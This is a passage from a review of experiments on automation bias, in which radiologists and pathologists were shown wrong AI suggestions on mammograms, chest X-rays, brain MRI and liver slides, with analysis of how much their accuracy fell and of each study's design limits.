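Other experiments found that heatmaps and explanations gave little protection. In the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, and radiologists who saw them made about as many errors as those who did not. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the improvement was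 not statistically significant. Marking the image may be more useful when the AI is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians received only correct advice and were most accurate when it was labelled as coming from an AI and included a visual annotation.

### Chest X-rays read with and without invented results

A chest X-ray experiment approved by Rhode Island Hospital's review board included a full session without AI, so it measured the loss of accuracy directly. Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 X-rays four times. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

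The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read the result aloud. The radiologists thought they were evaluating a different AI program each time, but a researcher had made up all the results. These were the same in all three sessions and wrong for 12 X-rays, showing "Normal" for four patients with cancer and "Abnormal" for eight without it. This gave the invented system an error rate of 13% and an AUC of 0.87. The experimenters told the radiologists that the AUC was above 0.85.

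In one of the three assisted sessions, the experimenters said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said that it would not be saved. In the third, they again said that it would stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. One radiologist suspected that the experiment was about the participants' behaviour, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

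| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" (4 X-rays) | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI said "Abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI's result was kept and no box was shown, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on the missed cancers and 35 points on the false alarms. Every increase in errors over the unaided session was statistically significant except the one for false alarms with a box (p = 0.052). The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate in the unaided session runs from 19.4% to 82.3%.

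Radiologists agreed with 86% of the false "Abnormal" results and only 33% of the false "Normal" ones, but both kinds of error reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount. This is because radiologists working alone had already recommended follow-up for about half of the healthy patients but had missed almost none of the cancers.

Assistance may still have helped overall, because the radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it on the 78 X-rays where the AI result was right. In the session with the result kept and no box, accuracy fell by an average of about 33 percentage points on the 12 X-rays where the result was wrong. Because those made up 13% of the X-rays, a gain of just over 5 points on the other 78 would offset the loss.

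#### The unaided session always came first

The researchers put the unaided session first so that AI results could not influence it. The radiologists had therefore already seen every X-ray when they read it with AI. An average of 114 days passed between sessions, so they probably remembered few of the images. If they did remember some, that should have made their readings with AI more accurate and the measured loss of accuracy too small.

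The order of the sessions does not easily explain the errors, because they moved in whichever direction the AI result pointed. Other changes over time could have worked in the opposite direction, but two possible ones don't fit the results. If radiologists had grown bored, their accuracy should have fallen on all X-rays, but it rose on those the AI got right. If they had become more willing to recommend a CT scan, false alarms would have risen and missed cancers would have fallen, but both rose.

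The order of the sessions matters much more for the box, because the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were reading each X-ray for the fourth time. They missed fewer of the four cancers than in the session with the result kept and no box (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04), even though the AI had called those four X-rays normal and so put no box on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays made searching easier and left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as good an explanation. With five radiologists and four cancers, the difference is only two or three readings out of 20.

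The researchers varied the order of the kept and deleted sessions. Radiologists gave fewer false alarms when they thought the AI result would be deleted (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.03), and the difference in missed cancers was not significant. One interpretation is that people are less willing to contradict an AI when there will be a record of the disagreement. The effect is small, about two readings out of 40.

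#### How the choice of cases affected the loss

The researchers think their experiment probably understated the effect of wrong results. They deliberately chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right, and they assume people are harder to mislead on them. That may be true, but accuracy on these cases also starts higher, so it can fall further.

The description fits only some of the cases. Radiologists working alone missed almost none of the four cancers, so those were easy. But they recommended unnecessary follow-up for about half of the eight healthy patients, which suggests that those X-rays were ambiguous even without the AI calling them abnormal.

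### Wrong advice labelled as human or AI

People also follow bad advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the apparent source of the advice matters. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays online, each with a short clinical description and diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others were told it came from an experienced radiologist.

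Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI. But the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them about equally whatever its stated source. Radiologists' opinions of AI may therefore not reliably predict how they will respond to its advice.

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2022), Branch, Santana and Hegdé gave practising radiologists a random number, presented as an earlier radiologist's estimate, before they judged a mammogram. The number shifted their judgments towards it and could lead them to overlook cancer. At least part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the influence of any earlier opinion, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

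The experiment by Gaube and colleagues also controlled for case difficulty. Each participant received inaccurate advice on two randomly chosen X-rays out of eight, so every X-ray appeared with accurate advice for some participants and inaccurate advice for others. Radiologists scored about 40 percentage points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians scored about 38 points higher.

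The experiment still had no group without advice. Both kinds of advice covered the same X-rays, so the 40-point gap is the gain from accurate advice plus the loss from inaccurate advice, but we can't tell how large each was. The individual results imply that radiologists were right about 50% of the time with inaccurate advice, and so about 90% of the time with accurate advice. If they would have scored 80% without advice, the gain was 10 points, the loss was 30 and the break-even error rate was 25%, equal to the share of advice that was wrong in the experiment. If they would have scored 60%, the gain was 30 points, the loss was 10 and the break-even error rate was 75%.

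Gaube and colleagues found that about 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of inaccurate advice and about 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. These shares are only slightly higher than the 25% expected for each group if every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right each time. They are therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are critical and others susceptible, and two cases per person are too few to identify who is easily misled. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including experience, significantly predicted who was misled.

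Inaccurate advice was particularly damaging on two X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers are known to overlook. Wrong advice may do the most harm when a reader can find the disease only by deliberately looking for it.

### Residents and wrong risk estimates from a language model

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also presented the same cases with right and wrong suggestions, to 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

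The residents read text reports of 15 fictional breast cases, without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the reports, and two radiologists had checked and edited them. Each report came with a percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation, both attributed to an AI. For each case, half the residents saw an appropriate risk estimate, and the other half saw one that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. The residents then assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

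| Residents and task | Accuracy with the right estimate | Accuracy with the wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All, management | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| All, BI-RADS | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Early-stage, management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, BI-RADS | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced, management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Almost the entire effect came from the early-stage residents. On malignant cases, they recommended the right management in 23 of 25 answers (92%) when the estimate was right and 12 of 25 (48%) when it was wrong. In practice, some of those errors could delay a cancer diagnosis. No residents read the reports without an estimate, so these gaps combine the benefit of right estimates with the harm of wrong ones, as in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

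Wrong estimates affected management decisions more than they affected BI-RADS categories, so the mammography experiments that recorded only categories may have missed some harm. A reader can put a finding in the right category and then choose the wrong next step. However, this experiment scored BI-RADS categories fairly leniently, treating 1 and 2 as equivalent to each other, and likewise 4 and 5.

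The advanced residents did almost as well when the AI was wrong, whereas the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did 37 points worse. The tasks were very different, because a text report already tells the reader what is in the image, so a resident who knows the rules can work out the right answer and see that the AI's estimate doesn't fit. The wrong estimates were also far from the right answer. Advanced residents gave them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, against 3 for early-stage residents. Their performance shows that training can help people reject a badly wrong number, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice a subtle abnormality that an AI had failed to mark.

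### Strengths and limits of invented suggestions

Inventing the AI's suggestions lets researchers choose which cases it gets wrong. They can show the same X-ray with right advice to one reader and wrong advice to another, so differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. They can also keep every AI result the same while changing the display or what readers believe will happen to the results. And they need far fewer cases than if they waited for a real system to miss enough cancers.

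The main drawback of invented errors is that they may not resemble those of a real system. Real errors usually have a cause in the image, such as overlapping tissue that looks like a mass or a tumour that is barely visible. An invented error may have no such cause, which could make it easier to reject. In the Rhode Island experiment, unaided radiologists missed only 2.7% of the cancers that the invented AI labelled normal. In the British experiment by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader missed 29% of the cancers that a real AI had failed to flag. The losses were still similar, at about 30 and 32 percentage points, so easier cases do not necessarily mean a smaller loss.

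Large errors can also mislead radiologists. In the online mammography experiment, the radiologists' ratings were furthest from the truth on the two breasts where the suggestion was off by two categories.

Invented systems also tend to be wrong unusually often.

| Experiment | Wrong suggestions | Comparison with unaided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct ones | None |
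| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 27% | Only where radiologists skipped the AI |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 30% | Separate session, always first |
| Rhode Island experiment | 13% | Separate session, always first |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | None |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 50% | None |

By comparison, the Japanese mammography system described earlier would be wrong in about 10% of ordinary screening cases. Frequent errors may make radiologists warier than they would be at work, but Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which probably made them less wary. Sánchez, who wrote about that experiment, and AuntMinnieEurope, which reported on the one by Pesapane and colleagues, do not treat the results as estimates of how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in practice.

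Participants who suspect they are being deceived are likely to check the AI more carefully than they would at work. One of the six Rhode Island radiologists partly saw through the cover story, and participants in other experiments may have had doubts they didn't report.

No patient depends on the radiologists' answers in these experiments. Participants in the online mammography experiment spent an average of 1.3 minutes on each mammogram, which is comparable to clinical reading, but mistakes had no consequences for them. Radiologists responsible for a patient might check a suggestion more carefully, but they might also be more reluctant to contradict an AI result that stays in the patient's file. The Rhode Island radiologists gave slightly more false alarms when they thought the AI result would be kept, although none of them faced a real risk of a lawsuit.

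## Experiments that use an AI system's real errors in radiology

An AI system's actual errors make a more realistic test than invented ones, but the system gives only one answer for each image, so researchers can't show some readers a right suggestion and others a wrong one. They need unaided readings of the same images to separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the case.

### Cancers that older mammography software missed

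Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to know how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. They could not learn this from the British CAD trial, because the software had missed only about 16 of its 60 cancers. They therefore put together a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's collection, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark.

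The set had to look ordinary because readers who noticed the software failing might have stopped relying on it. The researchers kept the number of cases and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial. They recruited 20 readers who had taken part in the trial and knew the software to be sensitive, and did not tell them that it would perform much worse this time.

Many readers seem not to have noticed. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but eight of them thought the new cases were at least as easy as those in the trial. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

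According to the paper's abstract, the software missed 50% of the cancers, but the main text gives 66%, which is correct. Of the 30 cancers, the software marked 10, marked only the wrong areas in 11 and placed no marks in 9, so it missed 20. Weighting readers' sensitivity by these numbers gives averages of 53% with marks and 68% without, which are close to the paper's overall results (52% and 68%). If the software had missed only half the cancers, the averages would have been about 60% and 74%.

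| What the software did | Cancers | Unaided sensitivity | Assisted sensitivity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
| Placed no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% | 25 points |

Across the 20 cancers that the software missed, sensitivity was about 57% unaided and 39% assisted, a difference of 18 points.

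#### Why the unaided readers came later

The original plan had no unaided readers, because the aim was to estimate how often people go wrong when the software does. But the assisted readers found only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers used the same software in the trial. The researchers could not tell whether missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were just very hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to look at the same cases without marks. These readers had no memory of the cases, but the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two conditions at random because the assisted readers had already finished.

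The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways. Twelve of the 20 assisted readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers. The assisted readers also found fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and they recalled fewer healthy women (their specificity was 90%, compared with 86% for the unaided readers). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would be expected if the assisted readers were simply more reluctant to recall anyone.

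By a rough calculation, general caution could explain the assisted readers' whole drop in sensitivity for cancers with misplaced marks, but only about 15 of the 25 points for unmarked ones. The calculation assumes that readers' suspicion follows a bell curve and that the assisted readers applied a stricter threshold, set to lower sensitivity from 90% to 81% on correctly marked cancers. The same threshold would lower it from 66% to 50% for cancers with misplaced marks and from 46% to 31% for unmarked ones. The assisted readers actually scored 53% and 21%. The absence of marks is the most likely explanation for the remaining 10 points for unmarked cancers, and it may explain more, because using the software could itself have made readers more cautious.

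The cancers were also unusually difficult. Six senior readers reviewed them knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, the difference on the unmarked cancers is still 21 points (54% unaided and 33% assisted).

Six unaided readers recalled one of those six women and four recalled another, but no assisted reader recalled either. If the cancers were invisible, the unaided readers must have reacted to something harmless elsewhere in the image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) found in *CAD in mammography* that about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers in the British trial were based on an area that was not the cancer. Some of the recalls lost in the 2004 experiment may therefore have been lucky, although a lucky recall can still lead to a diagnosis.

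#### What the absence of a mark told readers

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss on unmarked cancers. Readers may have searched less carefully when the software found nothing, or they may have noticed the abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The manufacturer intended the software only to help readers find abnormalities, not to help them judge what they had found.

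Either habit would have worked reasonably well for readers in the trial. Each set of 60 cases had 7 to 13 unmarked cases, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned from the trial that an unmarked case was usually not cancer, and nobody told them that the new set was different.

### Experiments in which the same radiologists read with and without marks

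Two other experiments with older software compared the same radiologists under different conditions, so differences between groups of readers can't explain the results. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001) reports the experiment with seven radiologists mentioned earlier. Each radiologist read 120 cases without marks and with four versions of the software's marks. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

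The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. Performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and radiologists missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas. Missing marks mattered more for clusters of calcifications, and false marks mattered more for masses. This may be because calcifications are tiny and hard to find, whereas it is often hard to decide whether a mass is real.

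Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes a 2006 experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues. Nineteen radiologists read mammograms from a set of 341, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), in sessions six months apart. For cancers diagnosed within a year, sensitivity barely changed when CAD had marked the cancer (82.7% unaided and 83.1% assisted). When CAD had not marked the cancer, sensitivity fell from 37.4% unaided to 30.1% assisted.

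This loss of about 7 points is much smaller than the 18 points in the British experiment, which fits the idea that some of the British difference came from the readers rather than the software. But even a small loss matters when the gain is only 0.4 points. By the formula for sensitivity, the gain and loss would cancel out if the software missed about 5% of cancers. The radiologists' sensitivities imply that it left roughly 40% of these cancers unmarked. Overall sensitivity was 63.2% without the software and 62% with it.

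### Cancers that a current AI system missed

The loss was larger in the experiment with a current AI system by Taib and colleagues, who published their full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system made by Lunit. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, wrongly marked 14 healthy women and correctly left the other 6 unmarked.

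Median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. On the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, which means the typical reader correctly cleared about two more women.

The fall in sensitivity seems to have been very consistent across readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for it. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between paired scores. If they applied it to the ten readers' scores, 0.002 is the smallest p value possible, and it would mean that every reader found fewer of these cancers the second time. Such a test shows only that other readers would probably do worse on the same 14 cancers, and provides little evidence about how they would do on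 different ones.

#### Did the AI cause the change?

Readers always did the unaided round first. Remembering the cases should have helped them in the second round, so memory is unlikely to explain why they missed more cancers. A general shift towards fewer recalls is harder to rule out. In the unaided round, readers had recalled 79% of the healthy women with false marks, far more than they would in ordinary work, and they might have become more selective in the second round even without the AI.

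*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports a chest X-ray experiment at Rhode Island Hospital that had the same fixed order, but errors there moved towards the AI's result. In the British experiment, readers recalled fewer women whether the AI had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm, which is the pattern a general shift would produce.

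Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show whether general caution explains the loss, because caution would tend to lower that sensitivity too. A better design would have half the readers start with the AI. Still, it would take a large shift in caution to lower experienced readers' sensitivity by about 30 percentage points. The AI's failure to mark the cancers probably caused a good part of the loss, but the 32-point figure does not isolate its effect.

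#### What the researchers and editorials recommend

Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should focus on reducing false negatives, because readers may dismiss false positives. They add that companies should do this without increasing the number of marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though cases with many marks may also be harder to read.

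For any given system these two aims conflict, because lowering the threshold for a mark catches more cancers but also produces more false marks. The threshold in this experiment was already low, at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, inaccurate marks could make radiologists miss more abnormalities elsewhere. Catching more cancers without adding false marks requires a more accurate system.

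Two editorials accompanied the paper. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna said readers showed good judgement about false marks but automation bias when marks were missing. "Good judgement" seems generous, because the typical reader still recalled 61% of the healthy women with false marks.

Clauser also warned that radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse, and recommended that each institution regularly test its system on its own cases. The 2004 questionnaire supports this concern, since several readers did not notice that the software had missed two-thirds of the cancers. In the other editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued for evaluating complete diagnostic systems instead of algorithms alone.

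### What eye tracking shows about missed cancers

Taib and colleagues also tracked readers' eye movements to learn how the misses arose. The eye moves in quick jumps separated by short pauses, called fixations, during which people take in most visual detail. When readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. When they looked at images of healthy women that the AI had falsely marked, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it.

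According to the researchers' abstract, the false positives had the shorter fixations, but news reports disagree about this. Hall's article matches the abstract and quotes a passage from the paper describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks, although the article gives the durations as 54 and 56 seconds. AuntMinnie reports that the missed cancers had the shorter fixations, and Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, likewise writes that readers spent less time looking at cases with cancer.

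The evidence that readers searched less for the missed cancers comes from the number of fixations, not their length. Across the whole image, that number fell by only about 6%, which seems too little to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. But the average could hide a bigger change around the cancer, since a reader can search nearly all of the breast as usual and still never look at the small area that contains it.

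The researchers conclude that readers missed the lesions because they put less effort into searching. The other explanation from 2004, that readers looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, also remains possible. Telling the two apart would require data on whether each reader looked at the cancer and for how long. The difference matters in practice because a reminder to search the whole breast might help readers who never look at the cancer, but not those who see it and dismiss it.

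Other eye-tracking research gives some support to the idea that marks redirect the search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with a real AI system. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right area, but a cancer in an unmarked area could get less attention. This result differs somewhat from that of Taib and colleagues, who saw changes in fixations only when the AI was wrong. However, they measured how often and how long readers paused, which can stay the same even if readers look in different places.

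Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes two 2012 experiments that tested searching and judging separately. Trafton Drew and colleagues showed 47 observers artificial images containing targets and other objects. Half the observers had software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. When the task was to find targets hidden in visual noise, those with the software missed more of the unmarked targets than those without it. The software caused no significant loss when the task was to tell targets apart from similar objects. A missing mark may therefore do more harm when disease is hard to find than when it is easy to find but hard to classify.

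### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied false positives in a different task. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Radiologists look for aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels, where harmless loops and branches can look very similar to them.

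Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI had made a false finding on ten of the scans and only correct findings on the other ten. Unlike the British experiment, this one had a cross-over design, in which the radiologists had AI assistance on half the scans in each session. The radiologists didn't know how the study worked or how many findings were false. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the AI was right, and the researchers told them to look at the AI's findings before the original images.

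For each artery, the radiologists rated an aneurysm as certainly absent, likely absent, likely present or certainly present. The first two columns of results below cover only the arteries with false AI findings, while sensitivity and specificity cover the whole set. Each group had three readers, and the arrows show the change from unaided to assisted reading.

| Readers | Rated "certainly absent" | MRI follow-up recommended | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
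|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 → 7 of 30 | 9 → 21 of 30 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 → 14 of 30 | 7 → 9 of 30 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 6 of 30 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

The false findings shifted the residents' ratings significantly towards an aneurysm and led them to recommend significantly more follow-up. The small shift among board-certified radiologists was not significant, and the neuroradiologists hardly changed. With only three people per group, the study can't show exactly how much experience is needed to resist false findings, but the difference between the residents and the neuroradiologists is large.

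Residents' specificity also fell by 15 points, but this was not statistically significant. For specificity, a reading counted as a false positive only when the reader rated an aneurysm as likely or certainly present. A resident who changed a rating from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" and ordered another scan would still count as correct.

The residents also gained the most, finding every aneurysm with the AI and only 69% without it. Whether this is worth the extra scans depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of people have one, a typical AI system would give false positives on about 16% of scans, and only one in nine of its positive results would be right. If residents responded as they did in the experiment, they would order about 65 extra MRI scans for every 1,000 people and find about six more people with aneurysms.

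This estimate leaves out any aneurysms that residents would miss because the AI had missed them, since the experiment did not test AI false negatives. False negatives are a concern because many of the readers assumed that the company had tuned the AI for high sensitivity and were not very worried about what it might miss.

### Why false positives mislead readers in some tasks but not others

The AI's false alarms increased errors among the residents in Munich and the radiologists in Rhode Island, but not among the British screening readers. The British result is more surprising, given the earlier experiments reviewed in *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on cancer detection with computer aids. In those experiments, false marks led readers to raise more false alarms.

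One reason may be that the British readers could not get much worse. The typical reader had already recalled about 11 of the 14 healthy women unaided, so the false marks could mislead that reader about only three more. The residents in Munich had been certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, so the AI could create doubt in a much larger share of their readings.

This explains why false marks did little harm, but not why readers improved. They may have improved partly because a mark with a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with suspicion scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious without the AI, and only two did with it. The researchers counted the AI's marks as false positives because their scores reached the threshold. But a reader who was already worried might well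 have taken a score of 10% as a sign that the area was fairly safe. In Rhode Island, the AI result was simply "Normal" or "Abnormal", so a false alarm could not reassure anyone.

The reader's skill probably matters too. A false mark shows the reader exactly where to look, so a neuroradiologist who recognises a harmless loop in an artery can quickly reject the mark. When the AI fails to mark an abnormality, the reader can catch it only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without AI. This may be why the neuroradiologists resisted false positives while British readers with a median of 14 years' experience still missed more cancers. No single experiment here compares both kinds of error across levels of experience, so the difference could also come from differences between the tasks.

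Radiologists who read mammograms also have more practice at rejecting marks. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists using CAD ignored more than two-thirds of its marks. This habit gives them some protection against false alarms, but it also leads them to dismiss correct marks.

However, false positives might lead to more unnecessary follow-up in practice than in an experiment, even among experts who aren't fooled, because disagreeing with the AI can have consequences. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, and that radiologists then have to justify disagreeing with it.

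False marks can influence readers even when the recall rate does not change. In the British CAD trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that a false mark made readers about 12 percentage points more likely to note the area and 5 points more likely to call it suspicious. Readers were about 4 points less likely to call a cancerous area suspicious when the software had not marked it correctly. These figures come only from women with cancer, but they suggest that both kinds of software error can influence experienced mammography readers.

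### A pooled estimate from five studies

*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, combines five studies of mammography, chest X-rays and MRI into an estimated odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). This means that the odds of a right answer are 4.89 times as high in one condition as in the other. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

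If the two conditions were unaided and assisted reading of cases that the AI got wrong, this would be a very large loss, enough to lower a reader's accuracy from 80% to about 45% (26% to 65% across the confidence interval). But at least one of the five studies made a different comparison. The poster reports that inexperienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI was wrong, with an odds ratio of 15.57. These figures come from Dratsch and colleagues, who compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no unaided readings.

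The odds ratio comparing physicians' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions can be large even when wrong suggestions do no harm. The chest X-ray experiment by Solomon and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy from wrong suggestions, yet its odds ratio is 4.8, almost the same as the pooled estimate.

The MRI study in the pool may well be the one by Kim and colleagues, which did compare assisted with unaided reading. Averaging its results with those from Dratsch and colleagues would mix the effect of a wrong suggestion with the benefit of a right one and with differences in case difficulty. The pooled estimate is therefore good evidence that radiologists do worse when the AI is wrong than when it is right, but it can't show how much wrong suggestions reduce their accuracy compared with unaided reading.

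The search for studies also covered only April 2016 to April 2026, so it excluded the 2004 experiment and the July 2026 paper by Taib and colleagues. Both measured sensitivity with and without assistance on cancers that a real system had missed.

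## Experiments with wrong suggestions in pathology

Four experiments have tested how pathologists respond to errors made by real AI systems. All four also recorded the same pathologists' answers on the same images without AI, which most of the radiology experiments with invented suggestions did not.

### Telling two liver cancers apart

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists at Stanford diagnosed 80 liver tumours. Half were hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, and half were cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. The distinction matters because a transplant is an accepted treatment for the first but often unsuitable for the second.

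Every pathologist read every slide twice, once with the AI and once without it, at least two weeks apart. Each session mixed assisted and unaided slides. For an assisted reading, the pathologist looked over the slide, cut out one or more patches of tumour and uploaded them. The program returned a heatmap and a probability for each cancer, and the pathologist then recorded a diagnosis.

Pathologists' accuracy was 89.8% unaided and 91.4% with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the AI, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times the unaided odds when its suggestion was right and about a quarter of the unaided odds when it was wrong. These ratios compare assisted with unaided readings of the same slides, so, unlike the pooled odds ratio from radiology, they measure the gain from right suggestions and the loss from wrong ones.

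The paper doesn't convert the odds ratios into percentages, but its other figures allow a close estimate. The AI was wrong in 139 of the 880 assisted readings, and the pathologists were right in about 79 of those, or 57%. The odds ratios imply that they would have been right 81% to 84% of the time on the same slides without AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and right ones raised it by about 7, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were wrong about 21% of the time. Its actual error rate of 16% was close to that, which is why assistance helped so little overall.

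The AI's errors seemed to mislead pathologists more on difficult tumours. When the AI was wrong, pathologists using it had an accuracy of 65% on tumours that still partly resembled normal tissue (grades 1 and 2) and 31% on those that barely did (grade 3). Kiani and colleagues compare the 31% with an unaided accuracy of 76% on grade 3 tumours, but the 76% covers all grade 3 tumours, including those the AI got right, so the wrong suggestions may well have lowered accuracy by less than 45 points.

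Wrong suggestions also reduced accuracy at every level of experience, including among specialists in digestive and liver disease. Two recently qualified pathologists who didn't fit any of the experience groups were the most accurate without AI, and their accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with it. They had few errors for the AI to correct. The overall improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded these two, so that result deserves little weight.

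The AI's answer depended on which patches the pathologist uploaded, so two pathologists could get different suggestions for the same slide. The researchers suspect that pathologists chose patches less carefully when they thought the diagnosis was obvious. If so, many wrong suggestions appeared when the pathologist was already sure of the answer, and a system that chose its own patches might have misled pathologists more often.

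The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) calls this experiment the most clinically informative of the pathology studies it discusses. It says few other studies have prospectively examined how pathologists behave when they use AI.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024). Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

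The participants, 25 of them fully qualified pathologists, judged 20 images online without AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with a real AI system's prediction on the screen. The system also showed one cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as non-tumour, and participants could switch on coloured dots that marked every cell it had detected. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because most of them came from datasets other than the one used to train it.

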